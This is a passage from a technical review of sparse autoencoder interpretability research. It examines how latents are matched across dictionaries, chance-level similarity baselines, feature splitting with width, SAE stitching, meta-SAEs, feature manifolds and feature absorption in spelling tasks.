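2. Set the cost of moving mass from latent *i* to latent *j* at $c_{ij} = 2(1 - \rho_{ij})$, so that identical activations cost nothing and latents that are never active together cost 2.
3. Find the plan *P*, where $P_{ij}$ is the mass moved from *i* to *j*, that minimises
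$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,c_{ij} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, a \otimes b),$$
with all mass leaving the first dictionary and exactly filling the second. Here *a* and *b* are the two sets of weights, and the KL term penalises plans that differ from spreading every latent's mass over the other dictionary in proportion to *b*. It makes the solution unique and quick to compute.

The total cost $\sum P_{ij}c_{ij}$ measures how different the dictionaries are, and the plan shows which latents the difference comes from.

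Suppose a latent in one dictionary splits into two in another. Both have the same decoder direction as the original, but one is active on inputs that carry 70% of the original's energy and the other on the remaining 30%. The plan sends 70% of the mass to the first and 30% to the second, which describes the split exactly. The activation similarities are √0.7 ≈ 0.84 and √0.3 ≈ 0.55, so a one-to-one rule with a threshold of 0.7 on activation similarity would match one of the two latents and leave the other unmatched. The split still counts as disagreement in the plan's total, because its average cost is 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 2.

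The plan can also show that a match is lopsided. In SAEs trained on a tiny story-writing model, Suvorikova and colleagues found two latents from different seeds that both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's mass goes to the second, but that is only 54.76% of the mass the second receives, so the second evidently covers more than the first.

This flexibility has drawbacks. The result depends on ε, and a large ε gives a noticeable cost even when a dictionary is compared with itself. The result also depends on the text, because both the weights and the similarities come from activations. The weights favour high-energy latents, but much of the cost still comes from low-energy ones. In SAEs with 3,072 and 6,144 latents on three models, the low-energy latents that together held about 10% of the energy accounted for 28% to 40% of the cost.

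Transport does not necessarily pick better counterparts than cosines do. An anonymous 2026 submission cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, tests both kinds of matching by removing latents and by substituting one for another.

### The similarity of unrelated latents

A score means little without knowing what unrelated dictionaries would get. The cosine between two random directions in *n* dimensions is roughly normal, with mean 0 and variance 1/*n*. For *n* = 768, the standard deviation is 0.036. But a nearest-neighbour rule takes the best of *M* candidates, and the largest of *M* such draws is close to

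$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{n}}.$$

If a latent is compared with 32,768 random latents in a model with 768 dimensions, the highest cosine similarity expected by chance is about √(2 ln 32,768 / 768), or 0.16. A million latents would raise it only to 0.19. The number of dimensions matters more, and in a model with 64 dimensions, even 64 random latents would give about 0.36.

Each score should be compared with its own chance level, the value that random dictionaries would get. Taking absolute cosines doubles the number of candidate matches and raises this level slightly, while one-to-one matching lowers it because some latents cannot be paired with their closest match. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, therefore compares every stability score with the same score computed on random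 dictionaries. When training was short, reconstruction could look converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but agreement in activations and effects lagged behind.

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, also from ICML 2026, Liu derives a more exact formula for the chance level, with results within 0.03% of simulated values. The mean maximum cosine eventually reached 0.73 in a small transformer with 128 dimensions, which is 2.44 times chance, and 4.3 to 4.7 times chance in Pythia-410M. These multiples are not comparable, because chance is about 0.30 in the small model and nearer 0.12 for a dictionary of 5,000 latents in Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions. Pythia-410M's larger multiple would therefore correspond to a cosine of only a little over 0.5. It is safer to report both the score and the chance level.

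Liu also found that agreement can rise for reasons unrelated to what the SAEs have learned. Resetting inactive latents early in training raised the score to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below that of SAEs trained without resets. The initial rise may have occurred because such resets often point latents at badly reconstructed inputs, which may be the same in both runs.

Random directions are a lenient baseline because real activations don't spread evenly over all dimensions, so decoder directions that follow them will be somewhat similar even when the latents are different features. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison of two 32K dictionaries on Pythia-160M, latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagreed still had an average similarity of 0.33, about twice chance. These latents may partly resemble each other, or the similarity may come only from the uneven spread of the activations.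 To control for this, Li trained SAEs on random data with the same covariance as the real activations. Only one of 5,120 pairs between real and control SAEs passed the causal test.

### What a threshold of 0.7 decides

A cosine threshold of 0.7 sets how much two related latents may differ and still count as the same feature. A threshold this high isn't needed to rule out coincidences, because a cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in any large model.

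A cosine cutoff of 0.7 allows two directions to differ by up to about 46 degrees, at which point each captures only 0.7² = 49% of the other's squared length. In Li's formula, even if the activation patterns are identical and *r* is at its best, the error is 1 − *c*², or 0.51 at a cosine of 0.7. That is about twice the limit of 0.25. To meet the limit, a pair needs a decoder cosine of at least 0.87. The decoder cutoff that best predicted the results of Li's causal test was higher, at 0.96. In one setting, 208 of 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed that test. But across the three settings, none of the 3,814 pairs with either cosine below 0.7 passed. So 0.7 on both cosines looks like a reasonable minimum for similar effects, but it doesn't guarantee them.

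Leask and colleagues chose the 0.7 threshold to predict whether adding a latent from a wider SAE to a narrower one would improve the reconstruction, rather than to identify matching features. Adding the latent tended to help when its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the narrower SAE was below 0.7. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose the activation contains a component of length 1 along the wide SAE's latent, and the narrow SAE approximates it with one latent at cosine *c*. The squared error is 1 − *c*². Adding the new latent at full strength counts part of the component twice and changes the squared error to *c*², which is lower only if *c* is below 1/√2, or 0.71. If the narrow SAE instead used three perpendicular latents, all at the same cosine to the new one, the break-even cosine would fall to 0.41. Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for Gemma Scope, again after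 exploratory analysis, although they do not give this reason. The threshold therefore tests whether a latent is redundant for a particular pair of dictionaries, and there is no reason to expect one value to suit every model.

The exact threshold would matter less if latents fell into two well-separated groups. An early post, *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, reported nearest-neighbour cosines with peaks near 0.3 and 1, and Paulo and Belrose also found a group of close matches and a group of poor ones. But the average similarity was 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed, so many of these pairs probably lie close to the threshold or below it. In Paulo and Belrose's example descriptions, both latents in a pair at 0.75 respond to percent signs, while in a pair at 0.44 one responds to legal citations and the other to punctuation. These examples can't show where the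 threshold should be, because Paulo and Belrose picked the ones above 0.7 for having two good descriptions and the ones below it for having one good and one bad.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several types of SAE on GPT-2. As they raised it, the share of stable latents fell and the share of unstable ones grew for every type, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. It is therefore fairly safe to say that one type of SAE is more reproducible than another, but any percentage of latents that recur holds only for the threshold used.

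## What happens to a feature when the dictionary gets wider?

Researchers have found that some of the extra latents in a wider dictionary divide up the inputs that a single latent covered in a narrower one, while others respond to something the narrower dictionary had no latent for. When a latent fails to recur at another width, the other dictionary may divide the same inputs differently, or it may have no latent for them.

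### The first observations

Bricken and colleagues described the first case in 2023 and called it feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. At 4,096 latents, three replaced it: one active mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on base64 strings that encode readable text.

Separating letters from digits helps with predicting the next token. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit never follows a single-digit token. The digit latent accordingly gives digits a much lower weight as the next token. In this case, the finer latents track a real difference in the model's predictions.

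In 2024 Anthropic trained much larger dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of the report on that work, describes a "San Francisco" latent in the 1M dictionary that becomes two latents at 4M and eleven at 34M. The two wider dictionaries also contain a group of latents about earthquakes, but none of the nearest latents in the 1M dictionary seems related to them.

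Anthropic also checked whole categories, such as the chemical elements, by looking for latents that respond specifically to each member. Elements that come up often in the training text almost always had a latent, while rare ones did not. Claude could list every London borough, but only about 60% of them had a latent even in the 34M dictionary. The SAEs and Claude trained on similar text, so it is unclear whether a feature has to be common in the model's training data or in the SAE's to get a latent.

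### SAE stitching

Examples like these don't show how often each case occurs. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to find out. They insert latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one trained on the same activations and see whether the reconstruction improves. If *A* is the set of latents kept from the narrow SAE and *B* the set taken from the wide one, the stitched reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in A} f_i(x)\,d_i + \sum_{j \in B} f'_j(x)\,d'_j,$$

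where *b* is an average of the two decoder biases, weighted by the number of latents from each SAE. The choice of *b* hardly matters, because the biases of the different SAEs are nearly identical.

Leask and colleagues call a latent novel if inserting it into the narrow SAE lowers the error, and a reconstruction latent if inserting it raises the error because the narrow SAE already covers the same information. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they use the decoder-cosine cutoffs described earlier (0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope) and count a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the narrow SAE is below the cutoff.

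Of the 1,536 latents in the second GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match among the 768 latents of the first. A change of seed explains little of this, because 94% of latents had a match when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal width. If each latent in the first dictionary kept exactly one counterpart in the second, 768 latents would remain, of which 657 are novel and only 111 could come from splitting. So at this step, most of the extra width seems to go to new directions rather than finer versions of old ones.

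Inserting all the novel latents cuts the narrow SAE's error by almost 10%. The wide SAE's error is 18% lower than the narrow SAE's (2.22 against 2.72), so the novel latents close about half the gap. The narrow SAE's error also rises more than the wide SAE's on inputs where the wider dictionary's "make sure" latent is active, by 0.59 compared with 0.29. The averages over all 657 latents show a similar pattern. However, every inserted latent also raises L0, so some of the 10% may come from using more latents per token.

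Reconstruction latents need different treatment because they have to replace latents in the narrower dictionary. Leask and colleagues link a narrow latent to a wide one whenever their cosine similarity is above the cutoff. They then swap each connected group as a unit, removing its narrow latents and inserting its wide ones. If a group has one narrow latent and two wide ones, for example, the two replace the one. By first inserting the novel latents and then swapping the groups, they moved step by step through the five narrowest dictionaries, from 768 latents to 12,288. The method also worked between the 16K and 32K dictionaries from Gemma Scope.

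Swaps almost always lower L0, but Leask and colleagues are inconsistent about how they affect the error. They say in one place that insertions and swaps both lower it on average, and in another that swaps generally raise it. The endpoints suggest that swaps lower the error overall, since inserting the novel latents brings it down only to about 2.45 and the wider dictionary reaches 2.22. Most individual swaps could still raise the error slightly if a few lower it a lot.

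### Composition

In some of the connected groups, a latent from the wider dictionary links to several from the narrower one. Splitting cannot explain these links, because a latent produced by splitting should have a single parent. Leask and colleagues think that such latents are compositions, and illustrate the idea with coloured shapes.

Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A wider SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate only one.

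The sparsity penalty favours the nine for the same reason that it can favour a "French and legal" latent. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each present with strength 1. Two separate latents incur an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing along the diagonal gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty falls by 29% and the number of active latents drops from two to one. This is true even if colour and shape are independent.

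The number of combinations also grows quickly. Four attributes with three values each need 12 basic latents but form 81 combinations, so extra width can remain useful long after the SAE has covered every basic feature.

The cosine cutoff can misclassify latents that combine more than two features. The blue-square direction has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", just high enough to count as a reconstruction latent. A latent that combines three perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the narrow SAE already had all three. Some of the 657 novel latents could be compositions like this, but not all of them. Inserting such a latent would count its parts twice and raise the error, but inserting all 657 lowered it.

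### Meta-SAEs

To test whether latents from a wide dictionary decompose into simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

The meta-latents often look sensible. For example, the latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

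The meta-latents also resemble ordinary latents in a dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with that of the most similar ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in wide dictionaries are compositions of latents in narrow ones.

The fit is much too good to be chance. Four directions picked from 2,304 random ones would capture at most about 8% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But the decoder directions could have this structure for a reason other than composition. In a cluster of latents for individual scientists, for example, each direction might be the sum of a shared part of length 0.74 and a perpendicular part of length 0.67 unique to that scientist. A single "scientist" meta-latent would then explain 0.74² = 55% of every direction in the cluster.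 The model might still represent each scientist as a unit, with directions that overlap because it makes similar predictions about all of them. Bricken and colleagues had already suggested that related features point in similar directions for this reason.

Some of the decompositions fit this reading better. The latent for the Android operating system has a meta-latent for Californian cities, and the one for rugby has a meta-latent for Ireland. Californian cities are associated with Android, and Ireland with rugby, but it is hard to see either as a part.

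The five-way test doesn't settle the matter, because the four wrong answers were random latents. Telling a latent for Einstein from one for rugby requires knowing only the general topic. A test with other German-speaking physicists as the wrong answers would be harder and more informative, since what distinguishes Einstein from them may lie in the 45% of the variance that the meta-SAE doesn't explain.

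Shi and colleagues object that the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights but was not tested with activations or interventions, so it is still unclear how meta-latents relate to the model's own units. One such intervention would be to replace the Einstein direction with its reconstruction from meta-latents and check whether the model still produces facts about Einstein.

The resemblance between meta-latents and the latents of a narrow dictionary doesn't show that meta-latents are more basic. A dictionary with too few latents can lower its reconstruction error by merging correlated features into one latent, which Shi and colleagues discuss as "hedging". A "scientist" latent in a narrow dictionary might be a basic feature of the model, or it might be a blend of features for individual scientists that the SAE had too few latents to separate.

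### Splitting without finer features

Leask and colleagues argue, in part, that dictionaries can keep splitting features when there is nothing finer to find. An experiment by Makelov and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, supports this. It used artificial data drawn from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were two features by construction, one per cloud. Yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two, for nearly any reasonable penalty. Since the random dictionary was not fitted to any sample, more data would not remove its advantage.

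Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives what happens as the width grows without limit. He studies an idealised problem with the usual reconstruction error and L1 penalty but no encoder, so that each input can use whichever latents suit it best. Suppose the best reconstruction of some input uses two latents with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ and activations $f_1$ and $f_2$. If there are latents to spare, one of them can point along $f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2$ and reconstruct the input alone. Its activation is the length of that sum, and

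$$\lVert f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 \rVert < f_1 + f_2$$

unless the two directions are the same. The reconstruction is unchanged and the penalty is lower, so the replacement always pays. In the limit, every ray of data leading out from the decoder bias has a latent of its own, except for inputs so close to the bias that they need no latent.

Splitting can stop early if the data lie on only a few rays. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four latents were active, one for each arm. Language model activations are unlikely to lie on so few rays, because each one mixes many features in different proportions. An unlimited dictionary trained with this objective would therefore be closer to a list of the inputs than to the "true features" that Bricken and colleagues conjectured.

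Dorrell's analysis also explains why the broad latent usually disappears when the narrow ones appear. For example, "labrador" is never present without "dog". He proves that a dictionary with one latent for each cannot be optimal, because some small change would always lower the loss. A stable dictionary has latents that exclude each other, such as "labrador", "poodle" and "any other dog". If the general latent remains but does not fire on labradors, the result is feature absorption. The model may well have a general "dog" feature even if no latent in a wide dictionary corresponds to it.

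It is less certain how far this applies to real SAEs, which have encoders and never reach a true optimum. Dorrell tested one consequence on an SAE for GPT-2 small. None of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 of its more active latents broke the condition that rules out a "dog" latent alongside a "labrador" latent. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, but the result suggests that training pushes real SAEs in the direction the theory predicts. The unlimited-width result is further from practice, since even the widest GPT-2 dictionary had only one latent for every 3,000 training tokens.

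These arguments show that splitting can happen without finer features, but not that it always does. The base64 latents differ in what they predict, which is some reason to think that split reflects finer features. The evidence is weaker in another case that Shi and colleagues report. Makelov and colleagues looked in GPT-2 small for a simple two-valued attribute, the position of a name in a sentence, and found it spread over at least ten latents. Each was active on a small set of prompts with no evident theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that those latents play separate causal roles.

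### Could there still be canonical units?

Stitching shows that narrow dictionaries are incomplete. They would also be incomplete if a canonical set of units existed and was larger than the dictionary, so this result is not evidence against canonical units. Meta-SAEs suggest that the latents in a wide dictionary are not atomic. We would expect this too if a canonical set existed and was smaller than the dictionary, because an SAE with spare latents would start to learn combinations of units.

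The two results are stronger together, because Leask and colleagues found both novel latents and apparent compositions in the step from 768 to 1,536 latents. An SAE seems to start combining features well before it has found them all, so there may be no width at which it has found every feature without combining any. If so, no choice of width makes an SAE canonical. The model could still have canonical units, which another objective might recover, or which might be scattered over dictionaries of several widths. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such units exist, and note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

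They advise trying several widths and keeping whichever works best for the task. No single width was best across their own tests. When they trained simple classifiers on the single most useful latent for each of eight datasets, the effect of width on accuracy varied by dataset. When they removed latents to erase one concept without disturbing others, wider dictionaries tended to do worse, though not with every increase in width.

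### New features or pieces of a continuous one?

Some features vary continuously rather than being simply present or absent. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) finds that Anthropic's Haiku model represents the number of characters on a line of text as a position along a curve. Researchers call such a continuous, multi-dimensional feature a feature manifold. An SAE can cover the curve with latents that are each active on one stretch of it, which is known as tiling. There is no obvious number of latents for this, so an SAE could use four, or forty that each cover a shorter stretch.

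Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask whether tiling could use up the latents that would otherwise find new features. They treat training as a problem of dividing *N* latents among features. If feature *i* is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it when it has $n_i$ latents, the best division minimises

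$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

If every feature is either present or absent, each needs only one latent. The best SAE with *N* latents then has one for each of the *N* most common features, and doubling the width doubles the number of features found. This agrees with the result for chemical elements in Claude, where only the common elements had latents.

Now suppose that every feature is a manifold on which extra latents keep helping, with a loss of $n^{-\beta}$, and that the frequencies fall off as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the best division, one more latent must be worth the same wherever it goes, so $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is equal for all features. This gives

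$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If β is larger than α, tiling quickly brings diminishing returns, and the number of features found still grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller than α, the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of all latents however wide the dictionary gets, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so going from 16K to 1M latents (64 times as many) would find only about 18 times as many features. Even one such manifold can greatly reduce the number of features found. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

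Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. To estimate α, they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they are active. They found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 on logarithmic axes and inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake, because by their own definition the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put Gemma Scope on the harmless side. The estimate is weak in any case, since tiling replaces one common latent with many rarer ones and so flattens the slope they measured.

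To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, extra latents kept helping. SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents on higher-dimensional spheres, with a β of about 0.05 for spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions. But when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distance more realistic, because a feature can usually be present more or less strongly, and they call this result the best argument that manifolds do no great harm.

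Dorrell's result weakens that reassurance. In his idealised problem, the best dictionary has one latent per ray whatever the distances along it, so the objective should still reward tiling. The early stop therefore probably comes from the encoder. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that a ReLU latent is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary. If such a latent has to be active on a point straight ahead at distance 0.5, it will also be active on points at distance 2 up to 75 degrees off to the side, so it cannot be a narrow tile. If all points are at distance 1, the boundary can sit close to them and the latent can cover only a few degrees.

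A TopK latent is active only if its pre-activation is positive and among the k highest. If all latents have unit-length encoder rows and equal biases, the latent nearest to the input in angle scores highest, however far away it is. TopK SAEs might therefore keep tiling where ReLU SAEs stop. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which use a fixed threshold for each latent.

If many latents tiled a low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring latents would have nearly parallel decoder directions. On a circle, 24 evenly spaced latents have a cosine of 0.97 with their neighbours. Michaud and colleagues looked for such pairs in Gemma Scope's dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In some of the SAEs, they found only 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour above that level. In the one they examined closely, the nearest neighbour of every such latent was never active. This is fairly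 good evidence against dense tiling of circles and simple curves, but much weaker evidence against dense tiling of manifolds with more dimensions, where thousands of latents can fit without any two being that close.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied known manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B, including years, days of the week, colours and temperatures. They trained five types of SAE and counted how many latents it takes to rebuild each manifold. Overall, the number was well above the manifold's own dimension. On the years manifold, most of the SAEs had some latents that respond to the final digit, and so become active once every ten years, and others that respond to the decade. So real SAEs do spread continuous features over many partly redundant latents. The researchers also found that they could group the latents belonging to one manifold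 using statistics on which latents are active together, but not using decoder cosines. The search for near-parallel directions in Gemma Scope could therefore have missed tiling.

Stitching has the same limitation. A new latent that covers part of a multidimensional manifold can have a cosine below 0.7 with every existing latent and still lower the error, so stitching would count it as novel even though the feature is not new. Counting the latents per manifold at several widths would distinguish new features from extra latents on old ones. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs at two widths, with 8 and 16 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions, but their main results average over both.

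## When does a general latent stop firing where it should?

Feature absorption, in which a "dog" latent fails to fire on labradors, occurs in real dictionaries as well as in Dorrell's idealised problem. A general latent can look right on its strongest examples and still miss some inputs it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the phenomenon and studied it through spelling, where the right answer is easy to check.

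Their main example comes from a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16K latents and an L0 of 59. One latent looks like a detector for tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S tokens it detects, is 0.81 out of 1. But it does not activate on "short". A second latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other forms of the word, activates instead.

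The "short" latent also encodes that the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to recognise tokens that start with S. The cosine between the probe's direction and the "short" latent's decoder direction is 0.12, about a fifth of the value for the main S latent. But the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the letter direction to the reconstruction. Setting it to zero greatly reduced the model's confidence that "short" starts with S, and no other latent had a comparable effect. After the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

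Absorption is harder to spot than ordinary splitting. In a layer 0 dictionary, one latent responds to tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with capital "L". Someone looking for the letter can find both latents, which together cover it. The examples that most activate the S latent all start with S, so looking at them doesn't reveal the tokens starting with S that it misses.

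### Why the objective favours the gap

Suppose that a general feature has direction *p* and a specific one has direction *c*, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. The general feature is present alone on 30% of tokens, both are present on 20%, and the specific feature never appears alone. A dictionary can represent these tokens in two ways without any error:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
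|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | *p* and *c* | *p* and (*p* + *c*)/√2 |
| Activations when the input is *p* | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations when the input is *p* + *c* | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Expected L1 penalty | 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.70 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.58 |
| Expected L0 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.70 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.50 |

The second solution is better on both counts, and the encoder can produce it with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. The general latent's encoder row is *p* − *c*, which gives 1 on *p* and 0 on *p* + *c*, and the specific latent's row is √2 *c*. The general latent's decoder still points along *p*, but its encoder subtracts the specific feature.

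Training can reach this solution gradually. Let the general latent's encoder row be *p* − δ*c* and the specific latent's decoder point along *c* + δ*p*, where δ runs from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (absorption). The reconstruction stays exact, and the L1 penalty on a token with both features is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to √2. With TopK, once the general latent drops out, the SAE can use its place among the *k* active latents to reduce error elsewhere. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, give a general argument of this kind for both L1 and TopK.

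Chanin and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial data with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. So absorption can happen even when the dictionary has a latent for every feature. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features showed the same pattern.

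When features vary in strength, the general latent may not switch off completely. An absorbing latent adds the general and specific features' directions, *p* and *c*, in a fixed proportion, so it cannot follow a change in only one of them. In one experiment, the general latent stayed weakly active as a correction, at 0.22 instead of 1.00, when both features had strength 1, and switched off when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption can also occur when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. When it did so 5% of the time, the general latent's activation still fell to 0.67 on inputs with both. Chanin and colleagues call these cases partial absorption.

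### Measuring absorption with first letters

To measure how often absorption happens in language models, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma prompts with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They took the activations at the new word and followed these steps for each letter:

1. Train a linear probe on the model's activations to recognise tokens that start with the letter.
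2. Train *k*-sparse probes, which are classifiers that can use only *k* latents of the SAE. A first classifier with an L1 penalty ranks the latents, and a second one uses the top *k*.
3. Raise *k* one step at a time. If another latent improves F1 by more than 0.03, count it as part of a split. For the letter L in the layer 0 dictionary, the second latent added about 0.08 and each later one less than 0.01, so the letter has two main latents.
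4. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
5. For those tokens, estimate how much setting each latent to zero would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the average of the other letters.
6. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

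The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the linear probe classifies correctly. When a letter has more than 200 tokens to test, the researchers estimate the number of absorbed tokens from a random sample of 200.

The rule leaves out cases where the main latent is still weakly active or where several latents together represent the letter, so it probably underestimates the rate in the layers it covers. It stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer, and changing the original token has little effect.

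### Lower L0 and greater width both bring more absorption

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. In the 16K and 65K dictionaries, the absorption rate rose as L0 fell and as width grew. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

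Lower L0 goes with more absorption. Chanin and colleagues write that absorption increases with higher sparsity, which means lower L0, and *SAEBench* lists reduced absorption among the benefits of a higher L0. This makes sense, because an SAE limited to fewer active latents gains more from representing two features with one latent.

Gemma Scope's 16K and 65K dictionaries also differ in training length and L0, so they are not ideal for isolating the effect of width. *SAEBench* provides a better test because its dictionaries of 4K, 16K and 65K latents all trained on the same amount of text, and the comparison averages over L0 levels between 40 and 200. Its metric also covers partial absorption, absorption by several latents and all layers, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier rates. Absorption again grew with width for all seven types of SAE, though only slightly for the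 Matryoshka type. ReLU SAEs did worst. The hierarchical designs beat the others by 30% to 40% on some measures, including absorption.

In Gemma Scope, first-letter latents at high L0 fired on more of the right tokens, but also on more of the wrong ones. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, and no dictionary matched the linear probe.

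A single exception usually removes little of what a general latent covers. Jin and colleagues examined 4,555 absorption pairs in SAEs with 65,536 latents. In the median pair, the general latent's energy (its summed squared activation) on tokens without the specific feature was about 82 times the specific feature's own energy. But a general latent can have many exceptions, and their total matters to anyone using it as a detector. Chanin and colleagues are especially concerned about latents meant to track bias or deceptive behaviour.

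### Is the probe direction the model's feature?

The absorption rate depends heavily on the linear probe, which helps determine both which tokens to test and which latents could be absorbing the letter. The metric treats the probe's direction as the model's "starts with S" feature. This assumption is common. For example, *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights of a linear probe as the ground-truth direction of a concept. But a probe can succeed by using information that the model does not use. Shi and colleagues therefore count a successful probe as weak evidence about a feature and require an intervention for stronger claims.

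Even if the model has a single feature for the letter, the probe may not point exactly along it, because a classifier's weights also depend on what else varies in the activations. The main S latent has a cosine of only about 0.6 with the probe, below the usual 0.7 threshold for treating two directions as the same. The cosine threshold for absorbing latents, 0.025, is so low that roughly one random direction in nine would pass it in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. Chanin and colleagues intend this threshold only as a quick first filter, and rely on testing whether changing the latent affects the model's answer.

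The intervention in the "short" example answers part of the objection. Removing the probe direction from the absorbing latent removed the latent's effect on the answer, which is good evidence that the model uses something along that direction to spell "short". But the detailed test covers only one word, and it doesn't show that the model has one general feature that the SAE has failed to represent properly.

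The model might instead store the first letter as part of its representation of each word, with no separate feature for "starts with S". Words with the same first letter could still share a direction that a probe would find. In that case, a latent for "short" that includes the letter would describe the model fairly, and the general latent would be an artifact. The synthetic data can't rule this out, because the researchers built a separate general feature into it. The sparsity penalty would favour the same gap in the general latent's firing under either account.

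An editing experiment by Chanin and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. They set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and activated the latent for another letter. In layers 7 to 9, this often changed the model's answer, but it worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. Absorption would explain the failures if another latent supplied the letter on those tokens. Consistent with this, the edits worked better in the 16K dictionaries than in the 65K ones, where absorption is more common. But differences in how the model stores each word could also explain the failures. A more direct test would change the probe direction in the activations themselves, without the SAE, and compare words with and without absorption.

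Spelling is also an unusual task with many opportunities for absorption, because every word has exactly one first letter and many common words have their own latents. Absorption rates for spelling may not carry over to broader concepts, or even to the same concept in another model. *SAEBench* reports substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M for absorption and other tests that rely on known concepts, perhaps because small models represent those concepts less well. Absorption may also occur outside spelling. For example, the Arabic-script latent does not fire on the Arabic prefix for "the", but nobody has a comparable rate for such cases.

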